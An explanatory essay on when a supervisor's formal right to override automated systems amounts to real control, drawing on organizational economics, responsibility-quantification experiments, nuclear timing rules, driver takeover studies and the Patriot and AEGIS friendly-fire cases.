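# When a human right to override an automated system is real authority

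## What an override right is and what it needs

Many automated systems have a supervisor, a person who is allowed to intervene. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, a radiologist can overrule the software that marked a scan, and an engineer can refuse a command that an AI model proposes to run on a company's computers. An override is any act by which a supervisor stops, rejects, corrects or reverses what the system does. Laws, contracts and company rules give supervisors formal authority, the recognized right to decide. This right alone does not guarantee what economists call real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

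A hypothetical technician works nights at a waterworks where software sets the chlorine dose. Her job description gives her the right to halt the dosing at any time, and the red button on her desk works. Her screen shows only the current dose, which rises and falls with the demand for water. One night a sensor drifts, and the software registers too little chlorine and raises the dose. The increase looks much like the previous night's, when people were simply using more water, so she has no way of knowing that she should press the button.

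Six conditions affect whether a right to override an automated system changes anything: time to act, sight of the system's state, retained skill, spare attention, backing from the organization, and freedom from punishment for stops that prove unnecessary. Meeting one of them may not be enough. Even if an employer gives a plant technician a second sensor reading, she may still have forgotten how to dose by hand, or know that the last technician who stopped the plant unnecessarily lost his bonus.

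### Before, during and after the action

An override can come at three moments. In approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a yes or no. In interruption, the system acts on its own and the supervisor breaks in. In reversal, the action is complete and the supervisor undoes it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg drew much the same lines in a talk that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarize. Her list of the forms human involvement can take includes approval of an AI system's output, monitoring with a chance to intervene, and examination of an output after somebody contests it. (Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, she points out, covers only some of these.)

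What is hard about a supervisor's job depends on when she can intervene. If the system needs her approval before it acts, she still has to see what is wrong with the proposal. This arrangement looks the safest because the request tells her when to look and nothing happens until she answers. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested it with 30 trained Boeing 757 pilots who had an undisputed right to refuse. The pilots went through eight descents in which air traffic control sent instructions and the aircraft's automation proposed how to carry them out. In every descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation implemented it badly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action through. They did worst on bad implementation, above all when the automation did more than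 they expected.

With interruption, nobody asks the supervisor for a decision. The process keeps running while she thinks and continues if she does nothing, as it does for the technician at the waterworks.

Reversal usually allows the most time, but only for effects that can still be undone. A hospital can correct a faulty scan report until a surgeon operates based on it, but nobody can take back water that people have already drunk. Reversal may also depend on the affected person noticing the problem and complaining. Its real advantage over the other two is that a reviewer looking back over several hundred cases may find a pattern that no single case would show.

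### Five steps from fault to effect

An override has five steps, whatever its timing. The supervisor notices that something may be wrong, diagnoses the problem, decides whether to intervene, and acts, and then the action has to take effect. The first four steps correspond closely to functions in a method that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, publishes for estimating how often people fail at a task in a nuclear plant. The NRC calls these functions detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams where a task needs it.

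Taking effect is a separate step because a supervisor can do everything right and still change nothing. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls choices that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options". Its examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the supervisor's actions by default.

Each of the six conditions serves one step more than the others, except time, which all of them draw on.

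| Step | Condition it leans on most | How it could fail at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Spare attention | A burst main keeps the technician on the telephone while the dose climbs |
| Diagnose | Sight of the system's state | The screen shows the dose and no independent reading of the water |
| Decide | Freedom from punishment for unnecessary stops | She remembers the colleague who lost his bonus |
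| Act | Retained skill | She halts the software but no longer knows how to dose by hand |
| Take effect | Backing from the organization | The duty manager restarts the software from home without asking her |
| All five | Time to act | Over-chlorinated water reaches the first houses in twenty minutes |

The pairing is approximate, since skill also helps with diagnosis. Someone who still doses by hand now and then will know what an ordinary rise looks like. Two properties of the system also matter. Observability is how easily a supervisor can tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, and it helps her notice and diagnose problems. Directability is how easily she can change or stop what the system is doing, and it matters once she has decided.

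Because an override needs every step, small weaknesses compound. Suppose each step succeeds nine times in ten. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If a supervisor is 90% reliable at each of five steps, about four faults in ten still get past her. Perfecting one step raises her overall success rate only to about 66%, and reaching 90% would require about 98% reliability at every step. These figures are invented, but the NRC method also multiplies the chances of success, because a critical task fails if any function it needs fails.

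Independence is a strong assumption. Exhaustion can make noticing, diagnosis and action all fail on the same night, which leaves more nights on which all three succeed. If all the failures fell on the same nights, the overall success rate would be 90%. The regulator's method partly avoids this problem by estimating how likely each step is to fail given that the preceding ones succeeded. These probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the steps are independent.

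The method handles time separately. It compares the time available, which is how long the supervisor has before an override is too late, with the time required, which is how long she needs to notice, diagnose, decide and act. The chance that the time required exceeds the time available, P<sub>t</sub>, then joins the chance of failing for other reasons, P<sub>c</sub>, in a single formula for overall failure:

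P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

If time runs out in one case in ten, the technician's 59% falls to 53%. The regulator counts the effect of feeling rushed separately, under P<sub>c</sub>, because haste makes people err even when they have enough time.

The calculation above leaves out the second chance that real supervisors sometimes get to correct a mistake. The NRC allows analysts to credit that chance only if recovery is still possible, a cue reveals the mistake, someone is assigned to watch for that cue, and enough time remains. A person working alone on a quiet night shift, with one number on the screen, may have no such cue.

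### Where the lists of conditions come from

Lists of what a supervisor needs are older than current AI. The NASA researcher Charles Billings wrote an influential one as automation was handling more and more of each airline flight. In earlier crashes at Detroit and Dallas, crews apparently had not checked that their aircraft were properly set up for takeoff, and the automatic warning meant to catch that omission also failed. Designers had installed such warnings as a backup, but after years of dependable service, pilots had come to treat them as the main alarm.

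Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, started from US aviation rules, which make the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and give him or her nearly unlimited authority to match. Billings argued that to command, a pilot must be actively involved, either in flying the aircraft or in managing whatever flies it. To be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable, because people recognize a failure by its departure from the behavior they expect. The automation should in turn monitor the pilot, who is also fallible, and each should have information about the other's intent.

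The technician fails Billings's test because she is not informed. Predictability does not help her either, since the faulty rise falls within the range she has learned to regard as normal. Billings assumes that the operator has authority, which is reasonable in a cockpit. But none of his principles covers an employer who reverses the pilot's decision or penalizes it afterwards, and none separately requires that the pilot have enough time or keep up their skills. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) later extended the guidance from aircraft to air traffic management.

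Engineers working on highly automated cars addressed a similar concern with a rule that ability, authority, control and responsibility should be in proportion. They use "ability" to mean the skill to perceive a situation, choose a response and carry it out, as well as resources such as time and tools. Under their rule, nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either. Control should rest with whoever has enough ability and authority for it, and those who had more control should carry more of the responsibility. By that standard, the waterworks has given its technician too much authority and responsibility for her ability. It can correct this by raising her ability or moving the responsibility elsewhere.

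The engineers also broke the rule of proportion on purpose in one case. In the European research project HAVEit, the automation could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver kept the right to override it because the law required that drivers always be able to. For a second or two, the driver therefore had authority without the ability to use it well. The project was stricter about handing control back. The automation withdrew only after it detected signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and force on the wheel or a pedal, and if the driver did not respond, it brought the car to a safe stop. This guards against driver and automation each leaving the steering to the other. The rule of proportion does not cover a supervisor who is able and entitled to act but holds back because acting will have bad consequences for her.

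Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, do have a place for such a person. They begin from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what someone needs in order to do that. Their answer has four parts:

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which actions would reduce the risk. It need not be perfect.
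- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course and follow through. A supervisor who has not slept lacks it, and so may one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly. Someone who overrides a university admissions system in order to push down applicants of color has the other three and lacks this one.

On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. The technician lacks epistemic access, so she is not morally responsible for the overdose, regardless of her job description.

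Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave time and skill out of their four requirements. They treat time pressure as something that reduces knowledge and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when the chance to override lasts a split second. They omit competence because a competent person is more likely to meet the four requirements. Their treatment of penalties is less convincing. They observe that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding, and they class this as a problem of intentions. But a technician who wants safe water and fears for her bonus has good intentions. The fault lies with whoever set up the bonus, and training her to care more would not fix it. The paper is also conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the links they draw between working conditions and the four requirements still need considerable empirical research.

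*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a larger group that includes two of the same people, tries to make the conditions usable. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what their intervention did. In this account, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available, that the supervisor detect it, and that she interpret it correctly. The technician's problem is that the information isn't available to her, so more training in how to read her screen wouldn't help.

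They separate oversight capability from intervention feasibility. Oversight capability covers a person's authority, skill, willingness, grasp of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task. Intervention feasibility covers the effort an action takes, the money or reputation that could be lost, the urgency, the harm a mistaken intervention would do, and what policy permits. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If halting the dosing means cutting off a town's water, a well-trained technician with full permission will still hesitate, and the remedy is an intermediate option, such as holding the dose at its last safe level.

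Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. One person handles individual outputs in real time, another watches for trends and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A supervisor who cannot fix a problem can pass it to another layer. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found the familiar risk that responsibility could become diffuse with two designated overseers. The exercise tested whether the template helps people plan, not whether anyone then caught more errors.

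The lists agree that permission to intervene is worth little to someone who cannot tell what the system is doing. They differ most in how they treat the organization. Billings could assume that nobody questioned the captain's authority. Gaube and colleagues give the organization the most attention. They count harm to reputation among the factors that decide whether an intervention is feasible, and they warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI system's output. None of the lists makes freedom from punishment a separate condition, or singles out the loss of skill that can follow when the automation does the work every day and the supervisor only watches.

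## Formal and real authority, and how to measure the gap

A chief executive who can veto anything her division managers propose may still approve nearly all of it because she has no time to study the alternatives. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this situation mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A principal holds formal authority, and an agent who works for her recommends a project. If she knows what the projects are worth, she picks the one she likes best, whatever he recommended. Otherwise, she accepts his recommendation, and he has real authority even though she could have overruled him.

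Accepting the agent's favorite project is the sensible choice for her. At least one possible project would do her serious harm, and without information she cannot tell which, so choosing for herself is too risky. Rejecting every project would earn her nothing, while the agent's favorite is worth something to her on average.

### Who learns and who decides

At the start, neither the principal nor the agent knows what any project is worth, and each chooses how hard to work at finding out. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. Raising these probabilities takes effort, measured by g<sub>P</sub>(E) for the principal and g<sub>A</sub>(e) for the agent, and each further increase takes more effort than the last. The principal's favorite project would bring her a profit B, and the agent's favorite would bring him a private benefit b, such as an easier job or better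 career prospects.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how far their interests agree. On average the principal gets αB from the agent's favorite project, and the agent gets βb from hers. Their payoffs are

u<sub>P</sub> = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g<sub>P</sub>(E)

u<sub>A</sub> = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g<sub>A</sub>(e).

With probability E the principal knows the options, and her favorite goes ahead. With probability (1 − E)e only the agent knows them, and his favorite goes ahead. If neither knows them, nothing happens. The agent's real authority is therefore the probability that he decides, (1 − E)e.

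Each of them works up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g<sub>P</sub>′(E)

(1 − E)b = g<sub>A</sub>′(e).

The terms on the right are the disutility of that last bit of effort. The principal learns less when the agent is diligent or shares her interests (first equation), because his proposals are then a good substitute for her own research. The agent learns less when the principal is more likely to overrule him (second equation).

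Suppose that B and b are both 1, that α and β are both 0.6, and that effort reduces the principal's payoff by E² and the agent's by e². The equations become 1 − 0.6e = 2E and 1 − E = 2e, so E is about 0.41 and e about 0.29. The agent decides in about 17% of cases. Now suppose that learning becomes harder for the principal, so that her effort reduces her payoff by 3E². E falls to about 0.12, e rises to about 0.44, and the agent decides in about 38% of cases, although the principal's right to overrule him has not changed.

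These percentages understate the shift because they include the many cases in which nobody learns anything and no project starts. Among the projects that go ahead, the share chosen by the agent rises from 30% to 76%. The principal's right also loses most of its value to her. Giving the decision to the agent permanently would lower her payoff by about 0.012 in the original case, but by only about 0.001 after the cost has tripled.

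### Why a principal may prefer to know less

Learning often becomes harder because the principal has too many people to supervise. Aghion and Tirole model this by making her cost depend on the total attention she gives to all her subordinates. With the figures above, a principal who divides her attention evenly among three agents gives each the same attention that the principal with tripled costs gives her only agent.

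The principal can benefit from being less informed. If she could fix her effort in advance and let the agent know, her best choice of E would be about 0.29 instead of 0.41, because the agent would worry less about being overruled and would work harder.

| Situation | E | e | Agent decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.41 | 0.29 | 17% | 0.346 |
| Principal's cost tripled | 0.12 | 0.44 | 38% | 0.308 |
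| Original costs, principal commits to learning less | 0.29 | 0.36 | 26% | 0.357 |

But the principal would want to break the promise. Once the agent has raised his effort to 0.36, her best reply is to go back up to an E of about 0.39, and an agent who foresees this will not believe her. The promise becomes believable when she has too much to do. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm choosing its best number of subordinates always takes on so many that the last one, at everyone's current level of effort, adds less than the attention he takes up is worth. They remark in a footnote that the principal would rather commit herself to playing golf, but nobody would believe her. A patient principal who deals with many agents can instead build a reputation for overruling them only when the stakes are high.

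Adding a second principal can also reduce scrutiny. If two co-owners split the profit equally, each bears the full burden of their own investigating but keeps only half the gain, and each hopes the other will do the work. In the example, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls to about 30%, from 41% with a single owner. Scrutiny can instead increase if one person's effort soon becomes extremely burdensome, because a second investigator then adds more than free-riding takes away.

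*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Part of the theory is harder to apply. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that work of this kind largely predates modern AI and does not consider an AI model as one of the decision-makers. A controller that sets a chlorine dose computes the same dose however often people overrule it, so a supervisor cannot encourage it by staying uninformed.

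The principal's equation still holds, and it implies that a supervisor will check a system less as its proposals improve. Suppose that a system always has a proposal ready, so that e is 1, and that α is 0.6. A supervisor whose disutility of effort is E² will then choose an E of 0.2, and the system will decide in 80% of cases. If its designers raise α to 0.9, she will choose an E of 0.05, and the system will decide in 95%. Her choice is rational because checking a better system is less likely to improve the outcome. But α is an average, and a high average can include a rare proposal that does great damage.

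Aghion and Tirole mostly set aside proposals that would lose the principal money, but in a footnote they consider an agent who might favor one. Even an uninformed principal can then use her authority by refusing to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the bad project.

The basic model does not include time pressure, but an extension lets the principal delay a product to investigate it while the time left to sell it runs down. The shorter that time, the sooner she stops checking and approves. Nobody in the model punishes the principal for overruling. The closest it comes is a variant in which reversing a project already under way costs a fixed sum, so she steps in only if more than that is at stake. The model also does not account for fading skill, because a principal who has learned the options is never wrong about them.

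### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Real authority is hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, examining whom the decisions benefit, or counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The count can mislead because subordinates may not propose what they expect a superior to reject.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate a number instead. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which a person must answer, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on what happens. Their measure of causal responsibility uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If an outcome Z can take several values with probabilities p, its entropy is

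H(Z) = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y stand for everything the automation measured, inferred and recommended. H(Z|Y) is then the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who already knows Y. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human, and define the human's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

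The share is 0 if the automation's output settles the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

A clerk decides on loan applications using software that recommends refusing half of them. She follows its recommendation 95% of the time, whether it recommends approval or refusal. To an observer who doesn't know the recommendation, approval and refusal are equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. An observer who knows it still has a 5% chance of guessing her decision wrong, which leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The clerk's share is therefore about 0.29. If she followed the software 99% of the time, her share would be about 0.08.

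The formula measures how much the clerk influences decisions, whether or not she improves them. She scores 0.29 whether she departs from the software only when it is wrong or departs from it just as often at random. A clerk who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0, because the software still determines what she does. The score can also be high when decisions barely vary. If the software recommended approval every time and the clerk refused one application in a thousand, the recommendation would explain none of the variation and she would score 1.

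How large the share should be depends mainly on who is better at the task. Douer and Meyer express this as sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person or machine can tell one kind of case from the other. A sensitivity of 0 is no better than guessing. Their example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a rational operator who makes the final decision. The operator's share falls below 20% once the weapon is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. The share rises again if the two use very different criteria, which are the amounts of evidence they require before acting. With a weapon three times as sensitive, a more than tenfold difference in criteria raises the operator's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

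The calculation gives the same answer whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator aborts, because the model leaves out time. Douer and Meyer take this result as a sign that the two arrangements differ less than people suppose, but an operator who must interrupt a process has a deadline that one who must approve it may not have. The model also leaves out workload, stress and training, and it assumes that neither person nor machine changes over time, which excludes fatigue and learning.

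### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

These predictions assume a perfectly rational person. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared them with what people do. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. The students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. Douer and Meyer gave half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with two systems, one with a sensitivity of 1, which classified 69% of items correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3, which classified 87% correctly.

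Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the system and how much it had added. Felt responsibility here therefore means a sense of having contributed, not a willingness to take the blame.

| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
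| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model did well except where students who were weak judges had a strong system. These students should have left almost everything to the system, but they overrated their own ability and kept nearly half the influence. This extra real authority led to more mistakes. Student and system together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, less than the 2.3 the system had by itself, so the students would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

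A second experiment, with 30 students who all had a sensitivity of 1, repeated that result, with a measured share of 43%. The experiment also included an equally sensitive system with a very different criterion, which flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the sound ones. A rational person should rely on such a system much less. The predicted share was 73%, and the students' measured share was 85%.

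Felt responsibility rose with the measured share, but it depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on what they had contributed. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a related effect after a drone crash. Participants given no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had a choice. The rectangle task was simple, gave immediate feedback and put nobody's job at risk, so it cannot show how people share decisions with a machine when a mistake has consequences for them.

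### A dairy where the operator should always obey

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. The operator may leave the control room, climb a ladder and look inside the container, which takes about 15 minutes.

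An alert that a container is empty is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators judged that without the alert they could tell a full container from an empty one nine times in ten. So even when an operator suspects a false alert, there is still about a 99.8% chance that the container is empty. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is zero.

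People at the dairy saw it differently. The researchers described a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker all held him responsible, and only a fellow operator thought he had acted mostly correctly. The survey had one respondent for each job, so it is only an illustration. But the critics had a point, because the calculation leaves out the option of calling the shift supervisor, who was away from the control room but had filled that very container half an hour earlier. That might have saved the milk.

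*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two further measures for single events, where an average over thousands of alerts cannot settle who was at fault. The first measures where the person's final judgment falls between the judgment supported by the system's information alone and the one supported by the person's own information. The closer it is to the system's, the smaller the person's share of responsibility. The second rates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. It divides e<sup>U</sup> for the chosen action by e<sup>U</sup> for the best one, where U is expected value. The operator who flushed the container scores 1, the maximum. But this score depends on the unit of value. An operator who suspected a false alert and went to look would score almost 0 with costs in shekels, and about 0.48 with costs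 in thousands of shekels.

The dairy calculation leaves out the personal consequences of a mistake for the operator. The factory does not fine him, but Douer and colleagues note that ruined milk hurts his reputation with managers and production workers. Douer and Meyer point out that in banking, the fear of losing a supervisor's trust affects how employees respond to fraud alerts. When the dairy operator suspects a false alert, he is right about once in 445 times. If he cared only about himself, he would go and check whenever he minded the blame for ruined milk more than 445 times as much as the climb. His calculated share of responsibility would then rise above zero, and the factory would lose money on nearly every check.

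## Time to act

The dairy operator can spend 15 minutes checking a container because no detergent flows until he presses the button. A supervisor who has to interrupt a running process has limited time. Her right to override can change the outcome only when she needs less time to get from noticing the fault to acting on it than she has available. Both the time needed and the time available vary from one occasion to the next.

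### Why averages mislead

Suppose an automated crane in a container port sometimes swings a load toward a walkway, and its supervisor then has 20 seconds to stop it. In drills, the median time to stop the crane is 15 seconds and the mean is 18. The supervisor has enough time by either average.

The averages hide the slow responses. Nobody can stop the crane in less than zero seconds, but someone who misreads the alarm or is looking at another screen may take a minute. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a common way to describe such lopsided data. If m is the median and σ the spread of the logarithms, the chance of running out of time with an allowance of t is

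P<sub>t</sub> = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a σ of 0.6, about two thirds of the responses take between 8 and 27 seconds. For an allowance of 20 seconds, ln(20/15)/0.6 is about 0.48, and P<sub>t</sub> is about 0.32. The supervisor is too late nearly one time in three.

| Time available | Too late if σ = 0.3 | Too late if σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
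| 15 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 20 seconds | 17% | 32% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 12% |
| 40 seconds | 0.05% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | under 0.01% | 1% |

Allowing twice the median response time is generous if people respond at similar speeds, but at the port, where speeds vary more, it still fails one time in eight. The port would need to allow four times the median to bring failures down to 1%. It might therefore gain more from finding out what delays its slowest responses than from speeding everyone up. With 20 seconds available, making every supervisor 20% faster would cut the failure rate from 32% to about 20%, while halving σ would cut it to 17%.

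The time available also varies, since a load swings faster in a strong wind. If the time available has a median of 40 seconds and a σ of 0.4, and varies independently of the supervisor's speed, she is too late about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A delayed alarm also leaves her less time. If it sounds five seconds after the load begins to drift, she has 15 seconds instead of the original 20 and is too late half the time.

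### What nuclear regulators will count on

Nuclear safety analysts "credit" a protective action when they assume it will happen. Regulators and standards bodies restrict when a plant may credit a human action.

The German rule is the simplest. BMUV's *Sicherheitsanforderungen an Kernkraftwerke* (2012, last amended in 2022), the environment ministry's safety requirements for nuclear plants, in principle bar a plant's safety case from relying on protective actions that someone must start by hand during the first 30 minutes of an accident. Operators may still act sooner, but automatic systems must be able to cope alone for half an hour. Over-chlorinated water from the waterworks reaches the first houses in twenty minutes, so under a rule like this the technician's red button would not count as a safeguard.

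In the United States, the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* explains that the 1984 edition gave designers simple timing requirements for deciding early on whether an operator or an automatic system should start the plant's safety equipment. The 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, kept that purpose. Its intervals were the minimums a design had to provide before it could rely on an operator's action, and GlobalSpec, a catalog of standards, notes that they were not meant as a basis for the action times in procedures or training. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits on manual actions. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

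Some older plants cannot keep their duplicate safety equipment far enough apart to be sure that one fire will spare one set. They may ask the NRC to let them rely instead on workers who go out into the plant and operate valves or breakers by hand. NRC staff judge these requests case by case, using *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) as a guide. It defines the time available as the time from the cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts.

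The guide separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if it succeeds in only one attempt out of three. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. To show reliability, a plant calculates the time available and times an established crew performing the action. It then allows for whatever the drill could not reproduce, such as smoke, a stiff handwheel, water on the floor, or a worker on the far side of the site when the fire starts.

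The regulator requires a timed drill because people estimate these times badly. In an extreme case, a complex job expected to take 30 minutes took nearly 90 in a fairly realistic demonstration. Other industries have also built safety cases on assumed response times. Boeing, for example, assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds.

In 2004, the NRC asked six experts how much time a plant should add to its drill result to allow for the delays of a real fire. In their first example, a fire threatens to open relief valves on the reactor, and a worker must pull the fuses to keep the valves shut. The drill takes nine minutes: five to detect and locate the fire, and four to brief the worker, walk to the cabinet, pull the fuses and report back. The time available is 20 minutes. The experts first estimated that a real fire would add anywhere from 1 to 30 minutes. After a discussion,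 the range narrowed to between 9 and 18 minutes, and the panel was converging on a rule of doubling the drill time. Doubling gives 18 minutes, which is within the 20 available, so the action passes.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because even after the discussion, two of the six experts' estimates implied a total of more than 20 minutes (21 and 27). In the panel's other examples, the estimates mostly implied adding 50% to 100% to the time shown in the drill. The panel finally recommended that the time available be at least double the drill time. The NRC later abandoned the regulation for which it had convened the panel. It kept the factor of two in the guide as an illustration and says plants need not always meet it.

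As with the crane, whether a factor of two is enough depends on the spread of times. A single drill reveals little about the spread because it produces one time from one crew, and that crew may have been fast. The panel knew of this problem and warned plants against choosing their most recently trained crew and letting it rehearse.

If the drill or the added margin shows that there is too little time, the plant can change the job, for example by sending more people or storing the tools where the work will happen. Otherwise it has to protect the equipment another way, such as with fire barriers and automatic sprinklers. The plant cannot count a supervisor's right to act as a safeguard merely because the right exists. This is a stricter standard than most organizations apply to an override.

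### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured response times most extensively in partly automated cars. The car drives itself until it meets something it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. The time budget is the time available between the signal and the car reaching the hazard. The takeover time, from the signal to the driver's response, measures part of the time required.

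*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers responded sooner on average when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing another visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request or no request. Age had no consistent effect.

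The most useful result for anyone setting a time limit may be that the mean and the standard deviation rose and fell together, so the mean predicts the variability, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the gap between the average driver and the slowest. The lognormal curve has the same property when σ stays fixed. For example, if a telephone call raised the crane supervisors' median from 15 to 18 seconds, the time within which 95% of them respond would rise from 40 to 48 seconds.

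The meta-analysis also found that drivers with longer time budgets generally took longer to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites this result in a review of later work. The time a driver needs thus depends partly on the time available, which complicates comparing the two. A driver who takes eight seconds when she has twelve might manage in five if she had to, though perhaps she would swerve more. An engineer therefore cannot compare response times from a relaxed test with the deadline in an emergency, or the other way round. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

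*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) acknowledges several limits of the meta-analysis. The drivers knew that they were in an experiment, and few studies involved trucks. Because the analysis used group means, individual drivers could have been much slower, and collisions happen among these outliers. The analysis also covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Many studies measure only the time until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, and few include the time she needs to understand the traffic again. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing why the car handed over control, and so act before completing the diagnosis. Designers who allow only for takeover time will give drivers too little time.

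### Missile crews with a veto

In air defense, overriding a system too hastily or too late can kill people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American systems with similar automation, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both find and track incoming aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors toward them. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

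During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of them involved misclassified coalition aircraft and killed three people. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. The guidance also warned that crews would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. A wrong classification can therefore mislead a crew that trusts it into thinking there is no time to question it.

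But lack of time explains only part of what happened. In some of the incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. These crews had more than a veto, since the missile would not have launched without them. Kahn and colleagues trace their readiness to confirm to training based on rote drills, Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and a habit of reacting quickly and trusting the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and technical failures, faulting the displays, the software and the way the Army operated the system. A few more seconds would have helped only a crew inclined to use them for checking. Requiring approval before an action doesn't always give a crew more time either, because a crew that thinks a missile is coming cannot safely wait.

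The Navy leans toward human judgment. Several qualified sailors help identify an AEGIS radar track, and they can do this by hand even while the system is working automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe could be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But even in this more skeptical service, if time was short and no correct reply came, sailors were to assume that the contact was an enemy, a rule that favored firing.

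In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, reported a descending military aircraft. Unlike the Patriot crews, who accepted bad information, they overrode good information under pressure.

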